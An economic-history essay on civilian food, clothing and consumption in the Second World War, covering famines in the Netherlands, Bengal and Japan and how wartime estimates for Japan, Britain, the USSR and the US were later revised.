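The Dutch famine began suddenly, after four years of occupation without one. Dutch officials had introduced rationing in 1939 and continued to run it during the occupation. They limited black-market trade and persuaded the Germans to accept fairly small exports. Until 1944, Dutch rations were only slightly below German ones. There were signs of strain, though nothing close to famine. In 1944, 13-year-old girls in Amsterdam were 5 cm shorter than girls of that age before the war, and boys were 2 cm shorter.

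In September 1944 the Allies freed the south of the Netherlands but failed to cross the Rhine. The Dutch government in exile called a railway strike to help the Allies, and the Germans responded by banning food transport to the west. They partly lifted the ban in November, but the canals soon froze, and the western cities had also lost the southern coal they used for heat and power. Bleker, de Rooij and colleagues (2021), in *Cohort profile*, describe official rations as adequate until September, when they dropped below 1,600 calories a day. Rations were under 750 calories by the end of November and about 500 in January.

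De Zwarte and colleagues cite an estimate of 23,000 excess deaths in the six largest cities of the western Netherlands between September 1944 and July 1945, mostly from hunger and related illness. Infant deaths roughly tripled in the three largest cities. In an Amsterdam hospital, women in the last months of pregnancy gained no weight on average, and their babies were 240 grams lighter than those born before the famine. Many people exposed to the famine before birth had poorer health decades later.

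Relief in the Netherlands was much better organised than in Greece or Asia. Between a third and half of the schoolchildren in the cities got at least three extra meals a week, and families in the north-east took in more than 40,000 children. Within a week of liberation in May 1945, rations were back above 1,000 calories a day, and by June they exceeded 2,000.

### Who had no claim on food

Bengal is the best test of whether war work protected people, because the same government treated city and countryside so differently. Calcutta's factory workers had guaranteed supplies, while the labourers and fishermen who starved made nothing the army needed. Even the officials who pleaded for food cited military need. Amery warned the cabinet that famine would disrupt supply operations and troop movements. Afterwards he wrote in his diary that, from the point of view of the war, Churchill might be right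 that "the starvation of anyhow under-fed Bengalis is less serious than sturdy Greeks". He added that this ignored Britain's responsibility to its empire.

In Bengal, growing rice usually protected a family from starvation, but Vietnamese farmers starved while producing what the Japanese army wanted, because they could not refuse to sell it. In both places, and in Greece, most victims had too little money or property to compete for food with armies, traders and salaried townspeople.

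The people who starved had little political voice. Amartya Sen has argued that famines are unlikely in democracies, where a free press and elections force governments to act. In Bengal the British had closed or censored newspapers that supported independence, and they withheld details of the Midnapur cyclone until January 1943 in case the Japanese could use them. The *Statesman*, Calcutta's leading English-language newspaper, repeated the official claim that hoarding was to blame for months before it printed photographs of the starving in August. In October it complained that censors had until recently kept news of the famine from the British public, whose government controlled the ships needed to bring in food.

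## Japan, 1937 to 1946: the collapse of civilian nutrition

Japanese civilians were close to famine when Japan surrendered in August 1945, even though it occupied some of the main rice-growing regions of Asia, where millions of people starved. Before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, the average person in Japan had about 2,000 calories a day, compared with 3,400 in the United States, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report (Pacific War)* (1946). The Japanese average fell to about 1,900 in 1944 and 1,680 in the summer of 1945. People could live on 2,000 calories because Japanese adults were smaller than Americans and the population was younger, but a loss of 320 calories was much harder to bear than it would have been in Britain or Germany.

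### Clothing before food

Full-scale war with China began in July 1937. By 1940 Japan was putting 17% of its output into the war and its munitions industries, compared with less than 3% in the United States. The Japanese government allocated scarce goods item by item under its Materials Mobilization Plan. *Development of the Material Mobilization Plan in a bird eye view* (2026) converts the plan's physical quantities into monetary values and finds that before 1944 it covered about half of the country's total supply of goods.

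Civilians lost cloth first. According to Takeda, the supply of cotton fabric had fallen to 14% of its 1937 level by 1941 and the supply of woollen fabric to 23%, and by 1943 both were down to 8%. Japan imported nearly all its raw cotton and wool, so importing less saved foreign currency for oil and scrap iron. People still had their old clothes, and rayon replaced some of the cotton, so what they had to wear declined less than the supply of these fabrics. Still, the cut was far deeper than in wartime Britain, where purchases of clothing and shoes fell by about a third.

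The government froze prices in September 1939 but at first exempted perishable foods. Before it froze those too, fruit and vegetable prices rose by 87% and seafood prices by 107%, as Wright (2010) reports in *In Search of “Silver Rice”*.

### The rice ration and what people ate

According to Aoki's *Short History of Epidemiology for Noninfectious Diseases in Japan. Part 3* (2008), ration books for rice came into use in April 1941. They entitled an ordinary consumer to 330 grams a day, which supplied 1,158 calories. The government kept the ration at that level until July 1945, then cut it to about 300 grams.

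The ration stayed the same size, but it contained less and less rice. Officials mixed in imported rice from 1940 and replaced part of the ration with potatoes from 1943. They also used wheat, barley, soybeans and coarse grains, though Wright notes that these did not always match the calories of the rice they replaced. VoxEU reports that the rice available in Japan fell from 153 to 119 kg per person a year over the war. By the end of the war, people were calling plain white rice "silver rice".

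The basic ration of 1,158 calories was too little to live on for long, but the average person ate far more. In 1944 the ration supplied about three-fifths of average intake. The rest came from vegetables, fish, extra rations for workers and the black market. Farmers also raised the average by eating their own crops. As early as 1942, people were paying black-market prices for nearly half of the fresh fish, vegetables and dried foods they bought. Supplies of fish, the main source of animal protein, fell by about half, from 64 grams per person a day around 1940 to 31 grams in 1945.

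People with few sources of extra food ate much less than average. Nurses at a Tokyo hospital had 1,475 calories a day in June 1944, two-thirds of what the country's nutrition institute recommended. Hideshiro Kameo, who taught German at a Tokyo school, told his wife to buy nothing on the black market. Both became bedridden and died of malnutrition.

Estimates of how far calorie consumption had fallen by 1945 range from a sixth to a third. Takeda estimates that food consumption held at its 1930s level until 1942, then fell to 87% of that level in 1943 and two-thirds in 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey implies a smaller fall, to 95% of the pre-war level in 1944 and 84% in the summer of 1945. Takeda's figure for 1945 may cover the whole year, including the food shortages of the autumn after the surrender, but that does not explain the difference in the earlier years. An American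 intelligence guide from 1945, which Wright cites, estimated a drop of 20%, from 2,270 to 1,816 calories.

### Ships, fertiliser and farm workers

Japan imported 19% of its calories before the war, or about 380 a day per person. It entered the war with 6 million tons of merchant shipping and assigned two-thirds of it to the armed forces. Planners expected to return those ships to civilian trade after the first conquests, but constant fighting from the Guadalcanal campaign of 1942 on made this impossible. Japan built, captured or requisitioned another 4.1 million tons during the war. American submarines, aircraft and mines, along with accidents, sank or disabled 8.9 million tons, so by the end Japan had little more than a tenth of its original fleet. Rice imports fell from 1,675,000 tons in the year to October 1940 to 236,000 in the year to October 1945.

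Japanese farms could not make up the difference. Farmers already used more labour and fertiliser per acre than farmers in any other country. Then fertiliser became scarce, and the army called up the younger farm workers as it grew from 1.7 million men to about 5 million. The fishing fleet lost boats, fuel and many of its fishing grounds.

In 1943 and 1944 the government made a last attempt to find more workers. It sent students, women and junior high school pupils into munitions plants, and in 1944 it put five million schoolchildren and students to work growing food. It also closed expensive restaurants and bars, opened public kitchens that served gruel, and stopped rationing sugar because there was hardly any left.

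The United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that by the summer of 1944 Japan could not transfer any more of its economy to the war. Food made up half of what remained for other uses. Civilians were getting practically no new clothes or household goods, and nobody was maintaining the railways and mines properly.

### Why the military burden was not 76%

In Harrison's comparison of the great powers, Japan's military burden rises from 43% in 1943 to 76% in 1944. Takeda's index of personal consumption (1937 = 100) falls from 82 in 1941 to 74 in 1943 and 61 in 1944. A military burden of 76% and a consumption index of 61 cannot both be true of the same domestic output.

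If the military had taken 76% of output in 1944, at most 24% would have been left for households, even with no civilian investment. Output was about 5% lower than in 1937, so that 24% would have been less than 23% of 1937 output. If this was 61% of what households consumed in 1937, they would have consumed at most 37% of output that year. German households consumed 55% of output in 1939, after years of heavy rearmament, and British households consumed 79% in 1938. A country as poor as Japan could hardly have fed and clothed its people on 37%.

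The economist Makoto Saito (2021) separates military spending at home from spending in the occupied territories in *日本は、第2次世界大戦の戦費をどのように調達し、どのように返済したのか*, a lecture on how Japan financed the war and repaid the debt.

| Billion yen | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Military spending, special war account | 29.8 | 73.5 |
| – spent in Japan | 20.0 | 30.0 |
| – spent in occupied territories | 9.8 | 43.5 |
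| Part of the total financed by banks in the occupied territories | 5.3 | 34.2 |
| Japan's national expenditure | 63.8 | 74.5 |
| Total as a share of national expenditure | 47% | 99% |
| Total less local financing, as a share | 38% | 53% |
| Spending in Japan, as a share | 31% | 40% |

Most of the overseas spending went on local goods rather than anything made in Japan. The army paid in local banknotes, many of them from banks that Japan had set up for the purpose. *On wartime money finance in the Japanese occupied territories* (Saito 2017) attributes the size of the sums to the Japanese government's practice of recording this spending at fixed exchange rates, whatever happened to local prices. From December 1941 to September 1944, wholesale prices rose about twentyfold in Shanghai and by a quarter in Tokyo. A sack of rice that cost 100 yuan at the start was recorded as 18 yen, and the same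 sack was later recorded as roughly 360 yen. Adjusted for these price rises, the 34.2 billion yen that the local banks supplied in 1944 was worth about 4.4 billion.

Without that local financing, military spending in 1944 was 53% of national expenditure. Some of the remaining military spending also bought foreign goods, so the share of Japan's own output was probably between 40 and 53%. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey got a similar result by a different method, using constant prices to put the war's share at 23% in 1941, 31% in 1942, 42% in 1943 and 52% in 1944. Harrison's 76% therefore almost certainly includes a great deal of overseas spending at inflated values. Japan mobilised further in 1944, but by 10 to 15 percentage points instead of 33.

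The consumption index fits a burden of 52% much better. The survey's figures imply that the output left after war spending fell by 27% between 1940 and 1944, and the index fell by 28%. But the survey estimated that total output grew by a quarter in those years, whereas Harrison and Saito both show a slight fall. With the same war shares and no growth, the output left after war spending would have fallen by 42%. The index may therefore overstate civilian living standards in 1944.

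### An official's account

One Japanese official thought living standards had fallen much further. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Interrogation No. 198* (1945) summarises an interview on 1 November 1945 with a Mr Imai, who ran the National Savings Bureau at the finance ministry. Imai considered living standards in 1935–37 adequate for people with jobs and used those years as his baseline.

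| Change from 1935–37 | Imai | Consumption index |
|---|---|---|
| 1937–41 | −20% | −6% |
| 1941–43 | about −50% | −20% |
| 1944 | "sub-minimum" | −37% |

According to Imai, the government had no concern for the standard of living. The army and navy took what they needed, and civilians "received the scraps that were left". Imai doubted that people would have tolerated this beyond December 1945.

His testimony has obvious weaknesses. He gave no source for his percentages, and his bureau had no figures for people's total income. He was also talking to the occupying army less than three months after the surrender, when a civilian official had good reason to blame the military. His claim that food in late 1944 was about half its pre-war level cannot be true of calories, but it may be roughly true of fish, sugar and the other foods that made meals pleasant.

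Later research nevertheless supports Imai more than it supports the index. *Interpolation of Japanʼs Household Consumption during World War II* (Koike 2020) reconstructs household spending from sources including a neglected 1942 survey, and allows for black-market prices. It finds that real consumption per head in 1944 was just over half its 1940 level, while older statistics put it at about 70%. Takeda's index shows that consumption had already fallen by 16% between 1937 and 1940, so the 1944 figure would have been roughly 45% of the 1937 level. Imai was therefore about right on the size of the fall, although he may have dated it a year or two early. He may also have been thinking mainly of the towns. By 1945 urban households were consuming only 30 to 40% as much as in 1940, whereas farm households stayed at 60 to 70% of their 1940 level from 1943 to 1946. Nationally, consumption per head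 had fallen back to its level of 1875–80.

### Weight, height and disease

Japanese people began losing weight before Pearl Harbor. In 1944 the health ministry's research institute traced the weights of 596 railway employees and 1,234 primary school teachers in five cities, and found a decline every year from 1939. Aoki gives the losses as 2.52 kg a year for the railway workers and 1.66 kg a year for the teachers, but these are more likely to be total losses. At 2.52 kg a year, a railway worker would have lost nearly 13 kg over five years, perhaps a quarter of his weight, which is hard to believe of men still working and receiving preferential supplies.

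Women applying to the nursing school at Kyoto Imperial University weighed much less from 1940 onwards and less again in 1945, and applicants' weights had not recovered by 1946. Male students at the university also lost weight from 1940. Newborn babies in Osaka were about 50 grams lighter than before. School medical records show that children were getting shorter and lighter from about 1941, more so in the cities than in farming areas.

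In a small experiment, men who ate less than about 1,750 calories a day and women who ate less than about 1,550 lost weight and could not keep up even light work. The national average in the summer of 1945 was 1,680. That average includes children, who need less than adults, so the average adult was probably still just above these levels, but anyone in a city with no relatives in the countryside could easily be below them.

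Tuberculosis became much more common, as did beriberi, a disease caused by too little vitamin B1. In January 1946 a survey of 177 student nurses in Chiba, near Tokyo, found beriberi in a fifth of those beyond their first year. Doctors in Osaka had been seeing patients wasted by hunger since about 1940, and reports followed from Kyoto and then Tokyo. At the end of 1944 the government set up a committee to study the condition, but it did not meet until after the surrender. Its findings should be read with some caution, because the government wanted them as evidence when it asked the American occupation authorities for food.

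Despite the collapse in nutrition, VoxEU finds no excess mortality from hunger in Japan during the war itself. Food was more evenly distributed than in Bengal or Greece, and the ration, though small, reached most people until near the end of the fighting.

### Who got more

The government bought the grain harvest and supplied the armed forces first. Imai thought that by the end of the war the army and navy were using about 80% of all civilian-type goods, including the extras they issued to munitions workers. Soldiers were the best fed as long as supplies could reach them, but half of the army supplies shipped from Japan in 1945 were sunk. Garrisons on Pacific islands that American forces had bypassed ran out of food, and some of the men resorted to cannibalism.

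Among civilians, miners and heavy industrial workers had larger rations. Shipyard workers received an extra 140 grams of staple food a day until June 1944 and then between 60 and 170 grams more, depending on how hard the work was. According to a 1944 report, intake at arms factories was good, at over 2,200 calories a day, though it varied between plants. Men also got more than women in the same type of job. Some office workers claimed to do heavy labour to get larger rations, and some families hid a death to keep collecting the dead person's ration.

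Imai thought salaried workers were much worse off than factory workers, because factories handed out food and clothing. People with preferential treatment, such as transport workers, had to buy only 10 to 20% of what they needed on the black market. A family man without it had to buy 40 to 50%, while a bachelor "could get along pretty well".

Farmers ate better than townspeople, but it is less certain that they were better off than before the war. Imai said that they had raised their standard of living by holding back part of their crops and selling it illegally. Koike's estimates suggest that they too were consuming about a third less than in 1940. Both accounts could be partly true, since farmers could eat their own rice and save cash but had very little cloth, soap or hardware to buy.

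The extra rations gave workers a reason to stay in their jobs, but the need for food also kept them away from work. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Strategic Bombing on Japanese Morale* (1947) reports that about three in five workers admitted to missing at least a day in the war months of 1945. The most common reason was sickness, followed by having to provide for their families. In July 1945, the government cut the rice ration and abolished the special rations for labourers.

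### Burned houses and evacuation

American bombers began regular raids from the Mariana Islands in November 1944. On the night of 9 March 1945 they switched to low-level attacks with firebombs and burned fifteen square miles of Tokyo. By August, air raids had destroyed about 2.5 million buildings, and roughly 30% of Japan's urban population had lost their homes. The Japanese authorities pulled down another 615,000 buildings, nearly a fifth of the total lost, to create firebreaks. The firebreaks did little to stop the fires, because bombs fell on both sides, but they gave people escape routes.

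The raids killed about 330,000 people, according to Japanese records. The American survey's interviews with a sample of the population implied 900,000 deaths, but the survey preferred the lower figure.

The University of Manchester's *The wartime evacuation of children, 1944-1945* describes how politicians argued over whether to send children out of the cities, because doing so would look like an admission that Japan was losing. Some families sent their children to relatives, and the government later organised mass evacuations of primary school pupils. Most adults left only when bombs had destroyed their homes or were about to. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that more than 8.5 million people left, a quarter of the cities' population. Plung's *The Impact of Urban Evacuation in Japan during World War II* (2021) puts the number at more than 10 million.

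Leaving was expensive even for people whose homes were still standing. The government allowed evacuees to take only two bundles each, so they had to sell their furniture and spare clothes for almost nothing or destroy them. About 2.3 million people left Tokyo this way, by Imai's account, and another 2.3 million fled after losing their homes. Most found safety and a friendly reception in the countryside, but they shared their hosts' food, which left villages with less to send to the towns. About a third of the evacuees were war workers, and only one in nine of these workers left because their workplace had moved.

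### How much was due to mobilization, blockade and bombing?

Mobilization caused most of the loss of clothing. Japan cut its textile supply by more than four-fifths before the United States entered the war, and the American and British embargo of July 1941 came too late to explain much of the cut.

Food supplies suffered more from the blockade. Japan used to import 380 calories per person a day, more than the entire fall of 320 calories by the summer of 1945. Rice imports fell by about 20 kg per person between 1940 and 1945, while the total rice supply fell by 34 kg. If these figures cover roughly the same years, lost imports account for somewhat more than half of the missing rice. Smaller harvests, caused partly by the army's demand for men, would account for the rest.

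Japan worsened the blockade's effect on the food supply by the way it used its ships. It sent two-thirds of them to support distant armies and, for most of the war, used much of the rest to import coal, ore and bauxite. It waited until March 1945 to give up iron ore and nearly all coal imports and reserve its remaining ships for food and salt. An earlier switch would have left civilians better fed but reduced weapons production.

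Bombing destroyed 221,000 tons of food, about 3 kg per person, or less than a week's supply. Its effect on distribution was larger, because damage to local transport made it hard to move supplies into and around the cities. The raids also destroyed 2 billion square yards of textiles, or 28 per person. Much of this cloth presumably belonged to the armed forces, since civilians had been getting almost none for years.

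Bombing caused most of the housing loss and affected morale more than hunger did. Nearly two-thirds of the Japanese whom the survey interviewed had come to feel unable to continue the war. A quarter of these blamed shortages of food and other goods, while more blamed air attacks.

Living conditions would have kept worsening even without the bombing. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that the loss of imports alone would have cut war production to 40 or 50% below its peak by August 1945. It described the Japanese economy as "being destroyed twice over", first by the blockade and then from the air. The railways were still running at the surrender. If American bombers had cut them as planned, farming districts could not have sent food to the cities, and the shortage would probably have become a famine.

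### Why Germans ate better

German civilians ate far more than Japanese civilians until the last months of the war. Takeda quotes the American survey's view that the Japanese were much closer than the Germans to dying of hunger or disease, and were already struggling before the bombing began. He attributes the difference to politics, arguing that the Nazis could not betray their own supporters because they had risen through elections and a mass movement, whereas Japan's government never took ordinary people's livelihoods into account.

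The consumption indexes exaggerate the contrast between Germany and Japan. If the German index is a national total, as seems likely, German consumption per head may have fallen by nearly a third by 1944, compared with 39% for Japan on the older statistics. Koike's estimates, which correct for black-market prices, show a considerably larger fall for Japan, but the German index used here has no similar correction.

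The difference in diet also has simpler explanations. Japan's output per head in 1938 was less than half of Germany's, so its people started much closer to subsistence. Germany could bring food from France and Ukraine by rail, while Japan had to bring it by sea. The Japanese government also showed some concern about hunger. It kept the staple ration at the same weight for more than four years, and at the end of the war it gave food priority over iron ore.

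Takeda's argument is more convincing for clothing and other goods, where Japan made much earlier and deeper cuts than Germany. It is also consistent with Imai's account that the military created a home defence force of 3 million men without telling the civilian government, which then had to feed and equip them. Japanese workers had almost no way to object, as trade union membership fell from 395,000 in 1937 to under 10,000 in 1940. But weak unions do not explain why Germans were treated better, because the Nazis had abolished free trade unions in 1933.

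### The harvest of 1945 and the deaths after surrender

The worst food shortage came after the fighting had ended. Bad weather damaged the rice crop in the autumn of 1945, and the harvest almost certainly fell by about 31%. Aoki gives the expected harvest as 5.87 million tons and describes it as "68.8% lower" than the year before, which would put the 1944 harvest at 18.8 million tons. *The Demographic Impact of World War II on Japan* (2015) gives a population of about 71 million in 1945, so a harvest that large would have provided about 265 kg of rice per person. Even before the shortages, people had only 153 kg each. If the 1945 crop was instead 68.8% of the previous one, the 1944 harvest was 8.5 million tons, or 120 kg per person, close to the 119 kg that VoxEU gives for the later part of the war.

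Even 5.87 million tons was disastrously low. Shared equally, it came to less than 230 grams per person a day, well below the ration, and farmers would not share it equally. The sweet potato crop also failed. Japan had lost Korea and Taiwan, which had supplied it with rice before the war, and needed American permission to import any food. The government applied in October and received it in November. The first shipment that Aoki lists, in January 1946, was about 900 tons of flour from Manila. In March, 25,000 tons of wheat arrived from the United States, about one day's ration for the whole country.

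Newspapers predicted that 10 million people would starve, which did not happen. The actual death toll is unknown. People were reported to be starving at Ueno station in Tokyo that autumn, and VoxEU puts famine deaths in the city at 100,000 in the second half of 1945. That seems high, since Tokyo had only about 3.5 million inhabitants left and nearly 3% of them would have had to die, about the same proportion as in the Bengal famine.

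Medical estimates from the time suggest a smaller number. The physician Kenta Omori thought that about 5% of Tokyo's residents had severe malnutrition and that 10 to 20% of such patients died. These rates would give roughly 18,000 to 35,000 deaths. This is a crude check, because more people may have fallen ill later and Omori's estimates for different groups ranged from 1 to 26%. Aoki, who lived through the period and saw such patients, found that complete records hardly exist.

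The black market kept many people alive. By 1946 Tokyo had 60,000 black-market stalls and shops. Official rice deliveries there arrived an average of nearly 19 days late that June. Tokyo's police chief told American officials that few of the people in the crowded street outside his window would be alive without the black market. That autumn's rice harvest was about average, and in November the government raised the ration to about 360 grams. Deliveries fell behind again the following summer. In October 1947 a Tokyo judge named Yamaguchi, who had refused to buy rice illegally, died of malnutrition.

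## How the wartime figures were corrected after 1945

Estimates of how much civilians gave up in the Second World War have changed greatly since 1945, mostly because scholars stopped trusting wartime prices. Koike's 2020 estimate for Japan, which allows for the black market, put consumption per head in 1944 at just over half its 1940 level, down from an earlier estimate of about 70%. Historians took decades to abandon the bombing analysts' view that Germany had a comfortable war economy. Statisticians already doubted their own totals when they made the first large comparison in 1945.

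### The Allied comparison of 1945

*Problems of International Comparisons of Income and Product* (Copeland, Jacobson and Clyman, 1947) describes how a committee of British, American and Canadian officials, chaired by Morris Copeland, compared civilian consumption in their countries. The committee sorted consumer spending into similar categories for each country and valued purchases per head at pre-war prices. For food, it used the work behind the Combined Food Board's *Food Consumption Levels in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom* (1944). For housing, it counted occupied dwellings.

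Purchases per head in Britain fell by 15 to 20% between 1938 and 1941 and then stayed slightly below the 1941 level until 1944. In the United States and Canada they were 10 to 15% higher in 1943 and 1944 than in 1939. According to *Impact of War*, an October 1945 newspaper report on the study, 22% of Britain's labour force was in the armed forces or civil defence, compared with 18% in the United States and 16% in Canada.

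The North American increase depends entirely on the starting year. In 1939 the United States still had mass unemployment, and the committee noted that 1941 was a fairer comparison with Britain in 1938. Measured from 1941, American and Canadian purchases did not rise. Two Commerce Department economists, quoted in *The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization for the Second World War*, wrote in 1943 that rearmament before Pearl Harbor had left the civilian economy "essentially undisturbed". Most of the increase was therefore recovery from the Depression before the United States entered the war.

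The committee also tried to compare the level of consumption in Britain and the United States, which was much harder because no single exchange rate worked. An article of clothing that cost a pound in Britain could cost from $1.96 to $10.25 in the United States. British alcohol consumption per head was 70% of the American level at British prices and 94% at American prices. The geometric mean of the two is 81%, which the committee printed as 80% because it rounded all these comparisons to the nearest 10%. It concluded that before the war Britons bought 10 to 20% less per head than Americans. Combined with the wartime changes, this implies that by 1944 Britons were buying only about 55 to 70% as much as Americans.

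Copeland and colleagues acknowledged faults in these figures. Purchases are a poor guide to the use of goods that last. In 1941 people could still wear clothes they had bought before the war, but by 1943 many British wardrobes were full of clothes that Americans would have considered worn out. People therefore felt the loss after purchases fell, and felt it more each year. Counting dwellings hides overcrowding and homelessness. In their example, the count is two houses whether eight people live four to a house, or six live three to a house and the other two have nowhere to live.

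Some spending should not have counted as civilian consumption. The committee could not always separate soldiers' purchases from civilians', and soldiers spent more than the average civilian on beer, amusements and train journeys. This probably explains part of the increase in these items in the British figures. Work clothes and fares to the factory also counted as consumption, although they were costs of earning a wage. Most of these errors made British civilians look better off than they were.

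The accounts were also misleading about net disinvestment. On paper, the United States ran down $22 billion of its civilian capital between 1942 and 1944. But by the end of 1944 it had spent almost $27 billion on munitions plants, airfields, emergency housing and merchant ships, some of which would be useful in peacetime. The British accounts left out bomb damage and sunken merchant ships, and so understated the loss of capital by perhaps 30%.

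### Soviet prices that moved in opposite directions

In January 1945 B. Sukharevskii, head of the national accounts section of Gosplan, the Soviet planning commission, warned his superior that the military share of national income did not show how far the economy had mobilised. *Soviet National Accounting for World War II* (Harrison 1993) reprints the figures that Sukharevskii's office calculated in two sets of prices. These figures cover material output, which excludes most services.

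| Billion rubles | 1940 | 1942, current prices | 1942, 1940 prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material output available | 368 | 329 | 224 |
| Defence | 70 | 125 | 128 |
| Left for other uses | 298 | 204 | 96 |
| Defence share | 19% | 38% | 57% |

Defence spending is almost the same in both sets of figures, because cheaper weapons offset the higher cost of the army's other supplies. The difference comes from civilian goods, which are worth less than half as much at 1940 prices.

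By 1943 weapons cost about 40% less than in 1940, while food on the farm markets cost ten times as much, so this food became about 17 times as expensive relative to weapons. A gun that cost as much as 100 kg of market food in 1940 cost as much as 6 kg in 1943. This is the extreme case, since most food was not sold on the farm markets. Harrison estimates that consumer prices rose about sixfold on average, or tenfold relative to weapons.

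The 57% figure is the right one for judging what happened to civilians. At 1940 prices, the goods left for uses other than defence fell by 68%, very close to the fall of about 65% in Harrison's later reconstruction. At current prices, they seem to have fallen by only 32%. The 38% figure is useful for judging how much more the government could have taken. Food had become so scarce and expensive that keeping civilians alive used up a large part of the value of output, which limited further mobilization.

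Outsiders knew none of this for decades. In 1947 the head of Gosplan, Nikolai Voznesenskii, published a military share of 29% for 1942, which left out everything soldiers consumed. Stalin dismissed him in March 1949, the police arrested him that October, and the government released no more war statistics until the 1960s. Soviet books then put the peak anywhere from 44 to 58%, usually without explaining what they counted or which prices they used.

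Harrison's own estimates also changed several times. In 1988 he thought that the war had taken three-quarters of Soviet national income in 1942 and 1943. Harrison (1989), in *Soviet National Income and the Burden of Defence, 1937 and 1940-1944*, raised the 1943 figure to 101% at 1937 prices, after he found that earlier scholars had underestimated weapons output. At current prices, the burden in 1944 was less than 30%. He called both results meaningless. The 101% figure would have left civilians with less than nothing, although they were clearly consuming more than imports and worn-out capital could have supplied.

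Repressed inflation makes the civilian share of the Soviet wartime economy look much too big when a large part of civilian supplies is valued at farm-market prices. The money supply trebled during the war, and people spent nearly all the cash they could not use in state shops on the small amount of food sold at farm markets. The market price was what a hungry family with spare rubles would pay for one more kilogram of potatoes, which was far more than an average kilogram cost to produce.

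Harrison built his later accounts from physical quantities, such as tons of steel, because Soviet managers had good reason to exaggerate the value of their output, by which their superiors judged them. Quantities were harder to falsify, because customers noticed missing deliveries and false reporting was a crime. The economist Evsey Domar compared the problem to eating in a restaurant with untrustworthy cooks, where it is safer to order a banana than hash.

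The physical series showed that official indexes left out some of the price increases for consumer goods and so understated the collapse in consumer goods output. The indexes also left out much of the fall in weapon prices. Officially, the defence industry produced 2.5 times as much in 1944 as in 1940, but the physical series show four times as much. The two errors partly cancel out in total output, but both make the military burden look too small. Harrison's interim estimate of the burden in 1993 was about two-thirds of output for 1942 and 1943, and by 1998 he had settled on 61%.

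Counting workers instead of rubles avoids the price problem, but the result depends on the definition of a war worker. Under a British classification, soldiers and people in munitions-related industries made up 35% of the Soviet working population in 1942. Including many of those who supplied the army and the arms factories with food, fuel and materials raises the share to 45%. Harrison traced the army's needs back through every industry and arrived at 52%.

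### Did American consumption fall?

The United States had a milder form of the same problem. In May 1942 the government froze most prices at their highest level of that March, then added rationing and wage controls to make the freeze work (Jaworski and Fishback 2014, *World War II*). By official figures, consumption per head was about 5% higher in 1944 than in 1940 and roughly the same as in 1941.

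In 1992 the economist Robert Higgs argued that consumption had fallen during the war, which these figures did not show. Sellers who could not raise prices offered poorer goods, stopped making cheap lines or sold illegally, so the official price index missed part of the inflation. Higgs replaced it with an index by Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz, who thought the official one was 7.7% too low in 1944. With 1939 as 100, Higgs's estimate of consumption per head falls from 108.7 in 1941 to 101.9 in 1943, then rises to 106.8 in 1945 and 126.1 in 1946, when peacetime goods returned.

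Other economists have made smaller and larger corrections. Geofrey Mills and Hugh Rockoff estimated hidden inflation in 1944 at 4.9%, while Simon Kuznets estimated it at 13.4%. Applying each correction to the same spending figures shows how much the result depends on the choice of correction.

| Whose prices | Hidden inflation in 1944 | Consumption per head, 1940–44 | Consumption per head, 1941–44 |
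|---|---|---|---|
| Official | none | +5% | +1% |
| Mills and Rockoff | 4.9% | about 0% | −4% |
| Friedman and Schwartz (used by Higgs) | 7.7% | −2% | −6% |
| Kuznets | 13.4% | −7% | −11% |

These results are rough because all three corrections adjust for the prices of the country's whole output, including weapons. Higgs thought consumer prices had risen faster than this average, which would make the fall larger. Kuznets's correction is probably the least suitable for consumer goods, since he disputed the official figures partly because of how they treated the price of munitions.

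Price Fishback, writing for VoxEU, sides with Higgs but overstates the case. He says adjusted consumption per head was below its 1940 level throughout the war, whereas Higgs's figures show it equal to the 1940 level in 1942 and 2.5% higher in 1945.

The best reply to Higgs measures consumption in physical quantities, which need no price index. *Guns and Ice Cream*, an economist's blog post based largely on Rockoff's work, reports that civilians bought about 5% more shoes a year in 1942–44 than in 1941, although shoes were rationed. They ate 154 pounds of meat per person in 1944, up from 142 in 1940. Rationing alone is therefore poor evidence that consumption fell, since Americans were earning far more than before and would have bought even more meat at the controlled price if they could. But shoes and meat were among the goods that held up best, while new cars were unavailable to civilians.

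According to the same post, the richest tenth of Americans received 45% of income in 1940 and 33% in 1945, so everyone else's share rose from 55% to 67%. People saved a lot of their income, but a shift this large means that average consumption could have fallen by a few per cent while most people consumed more.

Government surveys of household spending might have settled the argument, but economists largely forgot them. Henderson (2015), in *Consumer spending in World War II*, went back to the surveys from 1941, early 1942 and 1944. The 1944 survey covered 1,700 city households.

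| Average city household, dollars | 1941 | 1944 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income after tax | 2,372 | 3,115 | +31% |
| All consumption | 2,060 | 2,406 | +17% |
| Food and alcohol | 637 | 863 | +36% |
| Clothing | 247 | 385 | +56% |
| Medical care | 96 | 133 | +38% |
| Furnishings and equipment | 104 | 79 | −24% |
| Buying and running cars | 198 | 93 | −53% |

The official cost-of-living index rose by 19% between 1941 and 1944, so by 1944 the average city household was buying about 2% less. With Friedman and Schwartz's correction, the fall is about 9%. Households may also have been smaller in 1944, with so many men away, in which case consumption per person fell by less. Food prices officially rose by 29%, so households were probably buying about 5% more food. The surveys are good evidence that people shifted their spending from cars and furniture to food and clothes. They can't show whether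 total consumption fell, because households reported their spending in dollars, and converting dollars into quantities requires the disputed price index.

Higgs's other complaints are harder to put into figures. The manufacturing week lengthened from 38 hours in 1940 to 45 in 1944, and injuries per hour worked rose by over 30% by 1943. Many families moved to crowded towns for war work, and shoppers spent hours queuing. Rockoff, in *Reflections on Alexander Field's The Economic Consequences of U.S. Mobilization*, calls Field's recent book persuasive. Field finds that productivity fell during the war, so the extra output must have come from more labour and machinery. This supports Higgs's view that part of what Americans gave up for the war was their time. But a job was hardly a sacrifice for the many new workers who had been unemployed.

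The two sides differ by a fairly small amount. Even with Kuznets's correction, American consumption per head fell by 7% between 1940 and 1944, less than half the fall in British purchases since 1938. Jaworski and Fishback find the evidence inconclusive on the separate question of whether the war itself ended the Depression.

### Height, weight and death rates

Body measurements need no price index and reveal hardship that consumption figures miss. A munitions worker who eats the same amount while his shifts get longer will lose weight. Measurements of different groups also show who went short, which a national average of spending cannot.

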